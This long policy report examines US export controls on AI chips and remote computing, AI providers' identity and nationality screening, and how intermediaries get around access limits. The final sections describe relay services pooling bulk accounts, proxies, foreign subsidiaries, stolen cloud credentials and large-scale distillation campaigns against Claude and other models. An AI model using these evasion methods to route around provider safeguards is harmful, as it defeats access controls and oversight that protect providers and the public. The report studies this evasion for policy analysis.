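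The test suits companies much better than a nationality test would. A data centre operator can look up where a large customer is based and who owns it without asking for anyone's passport. A Chinese citizen who works for a German carmaker can use the carmaker's rented chips without affecting the result, though she could still need a deemed export licence to see controlled technology at an American firm. The test also ignores where the work takes place. A Brazilian company's Shanghai office would not count under section 744.24, although it would belong on the January rule's list of remote users.

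A company's headquarters can still be a poor guide to whether it poses a risk. Volvo Cars is based in Sweden but belongs to Geely, a Chinese group, so a data centre that rented it 800 H100s to develop driver-assistance software would probably need a licence. A company run by Chinese founders from a head office in Singapore, with no Chinese parent, would pass the test even if most of its engineers worked in Beijing. A data centre may notice such a company while carrying out its duty to investigate ownership, but ownership alone triggers the licence requirement only if the ultimate parent is a Chinese company.

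### Changes of use, the deadline and the exceptions

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later begins renting a significant volume to a Chinese company, whoever makes the change, such as the centre's owner or operator, needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the person who has the chips took no part in the original sale.

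Data centres that were already serving such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A pending application is not enough. At BIS's 2025 average of 62 days per application, an operator would have to apply by 17 December 2026, a month before the comment period ends. Operators that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". With this stated consequence, BIS relies on the operators' need for more chips and may avoid a dispute over whether a service that was lawful when it began has become a violation.

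The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which products a shopper sees or which videos appear in a feed. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception lets large Chinese retailers and social media companies keep some of their foreign computing, but it is harder to apply than the rest of the rule because the data centre operator has to know what the customer is running. An operator can find out who a customer is and how many chips it rents without inspecting its work, but the customer can switch the same chips from running a recommender to training a language model.

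A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This requirement does not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, if the sender files certain reports. An American cloud provider that files these reports could send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a destination licence, but it would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it knew that Chinese companies would use more than the threshold.

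Certain shipments already on their way when the rule took effect also have a 30-day grace period. Companies cannot use the EAR's *de minimis* rules to avoid section 744.24 by building American chips into a foreign server. Those rules can otherwise place a foreign-made product outside the regulations if it has only a small share of controlled American content.

### Why the rule does not depend on a release

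In June 2026, Commerce had to stretch the meaning of "release" to control chat sessions. The November rule avoids this problem because its licence requirement applies to the chip. Suppose a dealer in Taiwan sells 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Malaysia that plans to rent all of them to a company in Shenzhen. Sending the chips to Malaysia is a reexport, and the planned rental is the end use that requires a licence. BIS does not need to decide whether the engineers in Shenzhen receive anything when they log in.

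BIS has long used end-use controls of this kind, including those for weapons and military intelligence. It can apply them to chips made abroad because many are subject to the EAR as direct products of American technology or software. The rule therefore narrows BIS's earlier position in the cloud opinions without entirely overturning it, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes.

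BIS has little power under this rule over chips in the United States. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia, there is no export because no chip leaves the country, and no in-country transfer because that has to take place in a foreign country. BIS describes its concern as computing power in foreign data centres, and the new section does not appear to restrict the Virginia rental. Commerce would need another basis to restrict it, such as the ban on supporting foreign military intelligence or the Remote Access Security Act.

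The rule's legal basis is weaker when a data centre changes customers after receiving its chips. BIS then has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware, even though the hardware neither moves nor changes owner. The regulations support this because they already treat a change of use as a transfer, but it comes close to regulating the rental itself. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that involved remote access by these companies.

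### Whether model answers count as computing power

A hosted model uses chips to answer each prompt, so a company that buys answers also pays for computing. If buying answers counts as "indirect access" to computing power, section 744.24 could restrict hosted models as well as rented servers.

The wording gives this reading some support. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a company, and BIS's explanation mentions both training and running advanced models. When a Chinese bank sends millions of requests a day to an American model, someone is running an advanced model for the bank. Usage could also exceed the rule's threshold. If a developer served its model from 50,000 H100s in Malaysia, Chinese-headquartered customers would only need to use just over 1.5% of them.

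But the bank in this example buys text that the chips are used to produce. It cannot choose the software, install a program or use the chips for anything else. The threshold is also hard to apply to ordinary API traffic, because one chip may process requests from many customers at once and serve a different group a moment later. An operator can count the chips in a rental contract, but it would have to invent a method for assigning total processing performance (TPP) to a prompt.

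The two main cloud opinions reflect the same distinction. The 2009 opinion was about computing capacity, which the new rule restricts for certain customers. The 2014 opinion was about using finished applications on someone else's server, and nothing in BIS's explanation suggests that the agency meant to regulate applications in general. If it did, a Chinese company's use of ordinary business software could be regulated if the software ran on advanced chips.

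The better reading of the rule is that selling answers through a shared chat service or API does not count as providing computing power. Some other services are closer to a rental. If a Chinese company reserves 1,000 H100s to run an American developer's model for its staff alone, the developer has set aside hardware for it that is easy to identify and count. The case for requiring a licence is stronger still if the customer uploads its own model. Fine-tuning is less certain, but a long job on hundreds of dedicated chips looks much like renting them for training. Developers that sell these services from servers abroad have good reason to ask BIS for guidance before the comment period closes.

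Even on the broadest reading, the rule would not have the same effect as the June order. It would apply to chips in foreign data centres used by customers headquartered in China or a similar country, so it would not affect a Canadian subscriber or a French student in Boston. The developer could also serve its Chinese customers from data centres in the United States.

BIS could use the same design to target models more directly, by requiring a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that will provide a specified kind of model to specified companies. Commerce would not have to show that the users receive the weights, and the developer would know which customers to look for. But like section 744.24, such a rule could not restrict a model that runs on chips already in the United States.

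### Cost, reach and enforcement

Data centre operators have to investigate who owns their customers, monitor how much computing power each customer uses and perhaps build separate systems for Chinese customers. Some will also lose business because BIS refuses a licence or customers don't want to wait for one. Chinese companies might respond by buying more chips from Chinese manufacturers, which would cost American firms revenue and strengthen their competitors.

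The threshold answers part of this objection. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each chip, 758 H100s would cost about $13 million a year. It is reasonable to expect providers to investigate customers who spend that much, and they probably already do so to make sure they get paid. The same checks would be far more burdensome for a $20-a-month chat subscription. The objection about lost business is harder to answer, because the rule works only if it prevents some rentals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon Chinese chips become a good substitute, which BIS does not control.

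The rule also extends American law well beyond the United States. It can require a Malaysian company to ask Washington for permission to rent out equipment that it owns, in Malaysia, to a customer whose business is legal there. BIS can reply that the company bought the chips subject to American conditions, and that a ban on shipping them to Chinese companies means little if those companies can use them in a nearby country. This argument is persuasive for chips sold after 19 November 2026, because the buyer knows the terms. It is weaker for chips bought earlier, when BIS's published opinions gave operators good reason to think renting out computing capacity was unregulated.

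Enforcement may be the hardest part. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated data centres, giving it 3,500 chips without exceeding the threshold at any of them. Splitting the chips between sites would be inconvenient for training one large model, because chips working on the same model have to exchange data constantly. It would hinder running finished models much less, since each site could answer requests on its own. BIS could close this gap by counting a customer's rentals across all providers, but no single provider would know the total.

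BIS also has few ways to inspect a foreign data centre without the local government's help. It has tried to secure that help by warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system, and that companies involved could be put on the Entity List. These threats are credible against a country that wants to build a large AI industry on American chips. They could also lead its government to look for another supplier, especially if the penalties fell on companies that had done nothing wrong.

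## What it takes for a provider to screen its users

A data centre operator can afford to investigate a customer that spends $13 million a year, but an AI provider with 100 million chat accounts has to rely mostly on what people enter when they sign up. The provider collects most of those details to take payment or stop spam, and they provide little evidence of citizenship.

### From sign-up to the first prompt

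Suppose Lin, a Chinese citizen living in Toronto as a permanent resident of Canada, opens an account with an American AI provider. Verifying her email address confirms only that she can open that mailbox.

Next the provider sends a code to her phone. OpenAI's *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?* lists twelve countries where users can receive the code through WhatsApp instead of by text message. Entering the code proves that Lin can receive messages at a Canadian number, but not that she lives in Canada, because people keep their numbers when they move and some websites rent out numbers for a few minutes at a time.

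If a user pays by card, the first digits of the card number identify the bank that issued it and usually the country of issue. The bank has probably verified the user's identity, but it doesn't share its customer records with merchants. A prepaid card is weaker evidence, and a free account doesn't require a card.

Her requests come from a network address that commercial databases place in Toronto. If she uses a virtual private network (VPN), the provider sees the VPN server's address instead. It could block known VPN addresses, but many companies require their staff to use a VPN for security.

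Checking an identity document is usually the first step that ties the account to a particular person. Lin photographs her Chinese passport and takes a selfie, and software compares the two. If the passport is genuine, the provider learns her name, date of birth and citizenship, but not that she is a permanent resident of Canada. If she uses her Ontario driver's licence, it learns her address but not her citizenship. According to Gizmodo, a technology news site, driver's licences in most American states don't include citizenship either. A US passport proves citizenship, but only about half of Americans have one.

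The provider can also check Lin's name against restricted-party lists, which the US government lets anyone search for free. A match may well be a different person with the same name, so someone has to compare any birth dates and addresses on the list with Lin's.

If Lin signs up on behalf of her employer, the provider can look up the company's registration number to confirm that it exists and where it is based. Ownership also matters, because Treasury sanctions cover companies that are at least half owned by blocked parties, even if the companies are not on any list. But ownership is harder to check. Since March 2025, American companies have not had to report their owners to the Treasury, so the provider may have only the customer's word for who owns a private firm in Delaware.

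When Lin sends her first prompt, the provider sees her network address again but doesn't normally repeat the other checks. If she has given her password to a friend, the provider probably won't notice.

### Location, residence and nationality

Lin is a Chinese national who lives in Canada. If she visits her parents in Shanghai, a provider that serves only certain countries would block her there, though it would serve her in Toronto. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would have covered her in both places, because she is a foreign person.

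If a Chinese citizen who is a permanent resident of Canada flies to Boston, the EAR treat a release of technology to her there as an export to Canada. A provider that looked only at her passport would treat it as an export to China and might refuse her without a legal reason. The mistake would be worse with a Chinese citizen who has a green card, because the deemed export rule does not apply to green card holders.

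Other documents can help. A green card shows that the EAR do not treat the holder as foreign. If a user presented a US employment authorisation card, the provider would have to interpret its category code, because the holder might be a refugee, whom the EAR treat like a citizen, or the spouse of a temporary worker, whom they treat as foreign.

Business accounts are also difficult to screen because requests arrive with the company's API key and need not identify an individual employee. Greenberg Traurig warns that a nationality restriction could apply well beyond people who log in directly, because foreign employees, contractors and affiliates may use a model through internal tools or autonomous agents. If several colleagues set up a task for an agent, it isn't obvious whose nationality counts.

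### What Anthropic and OpenAI required in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both start by screening users by location. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API, and may block or suspend accounts that use the API or offer it to others anywhere else. Anthropic also has a list of supported regions, and its updated rules took effect on 12 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), those rules also exclude organisations that are incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that are controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. Anthropic, which had announced a majority-ownership rule in September 2025, called this a clarification.

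Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to customers who reach its Claude models through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to people who use other companies' products built on Claude. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that Anthropic's restrictions on Russian-controlled organisations also extend to cloud platforms.

Neither company asks every user for identification. Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks and other safety measures. Users need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Organisations also provide a legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, but Anthropic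 can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a similar system for some products and models. The identity document must come from a supported country. OpenAI accepts residence permits, so Lin could presumably use her Canadian permanent resident card. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. For businesses, OpenAI may also check official registration or tax records and run compliance screening. Applicants who fail verification keep the access they already have.

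The strictest checks apply to the most capable models for cybersecurity and biology. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in both fields and is open to the public, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI also requires separate review or approval for some models and programmes, even for verified customers.

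Anthropic published a change to its privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the June order. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, compared the old and new versions and found a new category called "Verification Data". It covers an image of an identity document and the information on it, "such as your ID number and date of birth", along with facial templates and the result of the check. The changes don't mention citizenship or nationality, although a passport would reveal them. This differs from the account of HSF Kramer, a law firm, which wrote that Anthropic changed the policy during the June shutdown to indicate that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, presumably to comply with the order.

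An Anthropic engineer also said the change was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to Gizmodo. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the change concerned a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it would let them appeal. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to consumer accounts, so the change would not have helped the company establish the nationality of people using Claude through business plans or the API.

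Some users suspect that Anthropic takes nationality into account. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes complaints from people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports. One said he lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Meduza notes that Anthropic's regional policy does not mention citizenship and that the company had not commented.

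Chinese citizens reported mixed results. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), one user passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, while others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. These reports don't establish that Anthropic bans people by nationality, because the users' other activity is unknown. Anthropic told the user in Georgia that it had detected "a large number of signals" of policy violations. But if Anthropic treats a passport as evidence of where someone lives, it will wrongly exclude emigrants. By 12 November, it had not published how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed.

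### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when very few users are prohibited. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to people it must refuse. Its check catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 9,500 accounts and misses 500. But 1% of the other 99,990,000 accounts is 999,900, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is actually prohibited:

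9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 999,900) ≈ 0.94%

The provider could close all the flagged accounts, but that would cut off about 105 honest customers for every prohibited one, or it could investigate them, which would mean more than a million reviews.

Now suppose the provider uses the same check only on 20,000 organisations that apply for a restricted cybersecurity model, and that 200 of them are prohibited. Prohibited users make up a much larger share of these applicants because the model is especially useful to attackers.

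| | Every account | Applicants for a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 100,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Prohibited accounts | 10,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 9,500 | 190 |
| Wrong flags | 999,900 | 198 |
| Flags that are correct | 0.94% | 49% |

Checking a smaller group makes the flags more reliable only if prohibited users are more common in that group. If the provider picked 20,000 accounts at random, about two would be prohibited, and over 99% of its flags would still be wrong. With this check, about one account in 96 must be prohibited for half the flags to be correct. A provider might reach that level by concentrating on accounts that use a dangerous capability, or on accounts that already show signs of evasion, such as a shared payment card.

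A provider could also run a second check on the accounts it has flagged. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave 9,025 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. But the mistakes are likely to be related. Someone whose name appears differently on two documents may fail both checks, and a spy with a good forged passport may pass both.

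If a provider checks users of only one model, nearly all the prohibited users can still use its other models. That is reasonable if the other models are much less dangerous, but it would not satisfy a rule like the June order, which had no exception for harmless uses.

### What screening costs

Software can check an identity document fairly cheaply. Stripe, a payments company, has advertised a price of $1.50 for verifying a document and selfie, which is less than a tenth of one month's revenue from a $20 subscription. A provider would have to recover the cost of checking free users in some other way. At Stripe's advertised price, checking 100 million users once would cost $150 million.

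Manual review costs much more per person. In its 2024 cloud proposal, the Commerce Department assumed that a customer check takes 20 minutes, which costs $39 at the manager's rate of about $118 an hour. Reviewing the million or so flags in the example would cost about $40 million and occupy roughly 170 people full time for a year. A provider could hire cheaper reviewers, but they would need to understand immigration documents from many countries.

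Screening mistakes can harm honest users. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a user who had failed verification because of a language mismatch in the document reader learned that OpenAI did not allow retries and that support staff could not reset the check. OpenAI now tells users whether they can retry or appeal, but still won't override a result manually. Anthropic allows several attempts and lets people contact its staff if those fail.

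Providers also lose customers who refuse to show identification. No one has publicly measured this loss for AI services, but after Pornhub began checking visitors' ages in Louisiana in 2023, its owner reported that traffic from the state fell by about 80%. People have stronger reasons to stay anonymous on a pornography site than on a chatbot, so an AI provider would probably lose a much smaller share. But as with pornography, users can easily move to a competitor that doesn't ask for identification, including one that hosts a Chinese open-weight model.

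Excluding customers by ownership can be expensive too. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that the company's majority-ownership rule would reduce its revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

A provider that collects passports also has to protect them. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained government ID photos of about 70,000 users through a customer service contractor. The users had sent the photos to appeal decisions about their age, as some of Anthropic's users do to appeal a flag. A specialist such as Persona keeps the images off the provider's own systems, but it holds documents from many services in one place.

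Selfies create a separate legal risk in the United States. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting face scans, and lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under this law. The state has since limited damages to one award per person, but a provider that negligently collected face scans from a million Illinois users without written consent could still be sued for $1 billion.

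Small providers are at a disadvantage because some of these costs don't depend on the number of users. If a start-up with 5,000 users hires one compliance specialist for $150,000 a year, it spends $30 per user. A company with 100 million users would spend a fraction of a cent per user on the same salary. A start-up that builds its product on a larger company's model may also have to collect information about its own users for that company, which is a potential competitor.

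An AI laboratory also has to manage its own foreign staff's access to controlled models. If some of them need a licence to work on a model, a team that shares code and test results all day cannot easily keep them away from the controlled material while they wait for one. The laboratory may be tempted to hire only Americans, which can be illegal.

### Discrimination in hiring and in service

The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers with at least four employees to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. The Act allows discrimination that a law, regulation or government contract requires, but the deemed export rule seldom requires any, because the EAR do not treat the protected groups as foreign persons and an employer needs no licence to share technology with them.

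Some companies have misread export rules as requiring them to exclude workers based on citizenship or immigration status, according to the Justice Department. The law firm Clifford Chance agreed in 2018 to pay $132,000 after it kept lawyers without US citizenship or with dual citizenship off a project involving arms export data. In 2019, Honda Aircraft agreed to pay $44,626 over job advertisements that excluded refugees and people with asylum.

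General Motors' mistake is especially relevant to AI laboratories because it concerned how the company collected information. The company combined its export control assessment with the check on each new employee's right to work, and demanded unexpired foreign passports from permanent residents, who can prove their right to work without one. It agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023. The Justice Department advises employers to keep the two processes separate, so a laboratory can ask about citizenship for export purposes but should not use the answers to demand extra documents for the employment check.

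These penalties are small for large companies, and the government's approach to enforcement can change. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, but it dropped the case in February 2025. The law still protects the same people, and they can file their own complaints.

The Act's ban on citizenship discrimination does not cover engineers on temporary visas, so a laboratory may be able to reject one to avoid applying for an export licence. But if it rejected only Chinese engineers, or treated Americans born in China differently, it could face a claim for national-origin discrimination.

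The hiring rules do not apply to customers, but the Unruh Civil Rights Act does in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. It forbids businesses to discriminate against people in the state by citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires discrimination based on verified immigration status. A valid federal order to exclude foreign persons would give a provider a strong defence. A provider that chose on its own to exclude Russian citizens living in San Francisco would have a much weaker defence, particularly if its published policy restricted only locations.

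### Privacy limits abroad

A provider that serves Europeans must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It must collect only the personal data it needs, use the data only for stated purposes, and delete it when those purposes end. It also needs a legal basis for processing the data. A "legal obligation" is one such basis, but an American order does not qualify because the GDPR recognises only obligations under EU law or the national law of a member state. The provider would probably have to argue that its legitimate interest in complying with American law outweighs the user's privacy.

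Face scans used to identify someone receive extra legal protection. A provider will usually need the user's explicit, freely given consent. Anthropic's privacy policy cites consent for people who choose to verify themselves with biometric data. If users who refuse a scan would lose a paid account, a regulator might find that their consent was not freely given. The provider could reduce this risk by offering another method, such as having a person inspect an identity document.

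*The Fable 5 Shutdown*, an article in the newsletter Privacy Pointers, warns that making access depend on nationality could push providers to collect passports and citizenship documents, which would create new duties to limit their storage and use. A provider could keep only the result and date of the check and delete the images. That would protect users if hackers broke in, but the provider would have less evidence to show BIS if it later questioned a decision.

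Digital IDs may eventually ease this conflict. EU governments are due to offer citizens and residents a digital wallet by the end of 2026, which will let them prove one fact, such as nationality, without showing the rest of a document. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI reject digital IDs. Their concern about fraud is reasonable, but the policy means users must reveal much more than the provider needs.

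European law may also restrict how a provider uses the answer. For many kinds of online service, the EU's 2018 geo-blocking regulation bars companies selling across EU borders from refusing consumers because of their nationality or place of residence. The regulation also protects non-EU citizens who live in the EU, so a Russian living in Berlin might have a claim against a provider that refused her because of her passport. An American export order would not clearly excuse the provider, since the regulation's exception covers restrictions under EU law or national laws that comply with it.

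### Banks and tiered access

Supporters of customer identification can point to banks, which already do it on a large scale. In 2023, about 96% of American households had a bank account, so most people can evidently pass an identity check. Banks complained about the cost of these checks but still offer cheap accounts. If society accepts the checks to prevent money laundering, it may reasonably accept them for a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

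The comparison with banks supports identifying customers more than sorting them by nationality. A bank doesn't have to refuse a customer for being Canadian. When a company opens an account, the bank checks the company, its main owners and someone who controls it, but it doesn't check the citizenship of everyone who will carry a company card. Banks also have some legal advantages over AI providers. Most banks are exempt from Illinois' biometric privacy law, for instance, and European banks can cite EU law as a reason to identify their customers.

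Tiered access is a more practical way to limit the cost. The provider lets most people use ordinary models with few checks and investigates only those who want the most dangerous capabilities. In the example with 20,000 applicants, identity checks at $1.50 each would cost $30,000. An hour of staff time on each application would add $2.4 million, which is still far less than it would cost to check every user. Staff could also ask why an applicant needs the model, which is better evidence of risk than a passport.

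Commerce moved towards this approach in June with its list of approved organisations for Mythos 5. A listed organisation has good reason to control its staff's use of the model, because it risks losing access if it doesn't.

The approach works only if the ordinary model's safeguards are effective, because someone who bypasses Fable 5.2's safeguards may obtain much of what the application process for Mythos 5.2 is meant to protect. Developers also release more capable models every few months, and if the restricted tier grows to include most of what customers use at work, providers will have to check more people.

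Applications also favour established institutions. A bank's security team can supply a registration number and a good explanation of its work, but an independent researcher who looks for software flaws may have neither an employer nor a company. Providers could accept evidence such as past vulnerability reports or a reference from a known organisation, though staff would have to assess these individually. Even a careful review establishes only who applied, and an approved company can still pass its API key to a contractor or customer the provider has never checked.

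## How intermediaries get around access limits

Screening can establish who holds an account, but the account holder may be passing on someone else's questions. A developer in Shanghai who wants an American model that its provider doesn't offer in China can pay an intermediary that has already passed the checks.

### What the provider sees

Some resellers have the provider's permission. Large cloud companies sell access to other firms' models under contract, and they keep customer records that the provider can ask about. An unauthorised reseller looks like any other business customer. It has a valid company registration and a working payment card, so it passes the identity check, but the check doesn't cover the people it resells access to. The main remaining clue is volume, because a three-person firm that sends as many requests as a bank is probably serving other people.

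Proxy services, which Chinese developers call transfer stations and security researchers call relays, hide that clue by dividing the work among many accounts. The service acquires accounts in bulk, gives each customer a separate key, and forwards requests from servers outside China. The provider sees the relay's location instead of the customer's, and any one account may look ordinary. Phone and identity checks do little if an account passed them before the service bought it. In ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Zilan Qian finds that every control American companies have added, from location blocks to live face scans, has led to a market for evading it. Providers can still look for similarities between accounts, such as a shared payment method or near-identical prompts.

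A user who has an account and only needs to appear to be elsewhere can buy a network proxy, which Chinese users call an "airport". *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) examined 35 of these services and found that many charge more for exit servers that can reach sought-after sites.

A company may be able to gain access through a foreign subsidiary without disguising anything. If a Shanghai company owns a software firm in Singapore, the firm's address, registration and bank account are all genuine, so it passes location and document checks. Only an ownership check would connect it with its parent. The provider might notice logins from Shanghai, but working hours would not reveal the connection because the two cities share a time zone.

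A request made with a stolen but valid cloud credential looks to the API like a legitimate request from the customer, according to the security firm Red Sky Alliance. The provider may notice a sudden change in the account's activity or spending, but sometimes it learns of the theft only when the customer gets the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* shows that thieves are looking for such access. It reports that researchers who set up decoy AI servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. These were attempts on decoys, so the figure doesn't show how many real accounts thieves took over.

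Applications that pass their users' prompts to a model can get around access limits without deception. For example, a Polish company might build a translation app on an American model, and someone in Shanghai might download it. The provider sees requests made with the Polish company's key, but it never screened the app's users. It can still inspect the prompts, and it can ask the developer to attach a separate identifier for each user, which at least shows when one person is responsible for most of the suspicious requests.

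### How large the resale market is

Team Cymru, a company that sells data on internet threats, has the best count of relays. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). Nearly all of the first group ran one of two free programs by the same developer. The relays were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so an AI provider could not shut off the market by persuading one or two hosts to cooperate.

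Team Cymru also measured traffic over eight days in late August and found that more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays hosted in the United States. Seventeen relays sent about 81 GB directly to Anthropic's API and received about 1.4 GB back. The researchers thought the amount sent could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the prompts and did not claim to have confirmed distillation. The ratio of data sent to data received is weak evidence of distillation, because someone collecting answers to train a model would want long answers, whereas ordinary coding tools resend files and earlier conversation with each request, which makes uploads much bigger than replies.

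Relays sell access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price, according to research by Qian reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays and found median discounts above 94% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of official credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Lenhard works on detecting this kind of fraud and so has a reason to stress its scale, but anyone can check the advertised prices.

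Relays can charge so little partly because some use stolen credentials or free promotional credit. According to Tom's Hardware, they also sell customers' prompts and answers as training data. And some don't supply the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. It tested 24 model endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a check that tries to identify a model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the services.

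*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar problem with newer models. It compared 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with the official services. Answers differed noticeably at seven of the ten cheap relays and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and when the team repeated the tests, some relays moved into or out of the group with noticeable differences. The sample covered only relays with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal, so it may not represent those used in China.

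Researchers outside the AI industry carried out both studies, and neither team could see which model produced an answer. But the studies are good reason not to treat every relay customer as someone who has got around an access limit, because some have paid for Claude and received a much weaker model.

The sellers are harder to identify. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to American models. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) examines how cryptocurrency helps the trade. The company sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, which would miss resellers that take yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

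### The distillation campaigns

Chinese AI laboratories are the intermediaries' most controversial alleged customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic relied on patterns across accounts to detect the activity, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt.

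Anthropic could measure the traffic directly, including shared payment methods and synchronised timing, but it had to infer who was behind it. For Moonshot, it matched request metadata with the public profiles of senior staff, and it says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Those matches are strong evidence if correct. Anthropic says the traffic it attributes to MiniMax fitted the company's public product plans, and that nearly half of it moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. The quick switch is less distinctive evidence, because many heavy users would do the same. Proxy services make attribution harder still. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

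Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls. It argued for chip restrictions in the same announcement and did not publish the records behind its attributions.

OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, the company said that accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" had reached its models through third-party routers that masked their source. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI also suggested in the memo that blocking had not ended the problem. Just Security treats the memo as corroborating Anthropic's account, but it supports only the claim about DeepSeek, the smallest of the three campaigns, and OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

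In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Techzine reports that Google has seen campaigns of more than 100 million prompts.

The US government went furthest in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies name six Chinese companies, describe distillation as the core of their strategy, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They may have intelligence that outsiders lack, but one of their claims can't be right as written. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have used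 them only for later versions.

It is therefore well established that someone used disguised accounts to extract answers from American models on a very large scale. The evidence that particular Chinese laboratories did so is good but comes almost entirely from their competitors and the US government. It is least certain how much the answers improved the laboratories' models, because an outsider would have to know what else went into the training to judge their effect.

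### Ownership bars and the 50% rule

Subsidiaries need a different response because their documents are genuine. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from places such as China kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called this the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company.

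BIS adopted its own ownership rule the same month. If one or more companies on the Entity List or certain other lists owned at least 50% of a business, that business would need the same licences as its owners. BIS would apply the test at each link in a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned 60% of a holding company that owned 60% of a software firm, the rule would cover the software firm, even though the listed company's economic stake in it would be only 36%.

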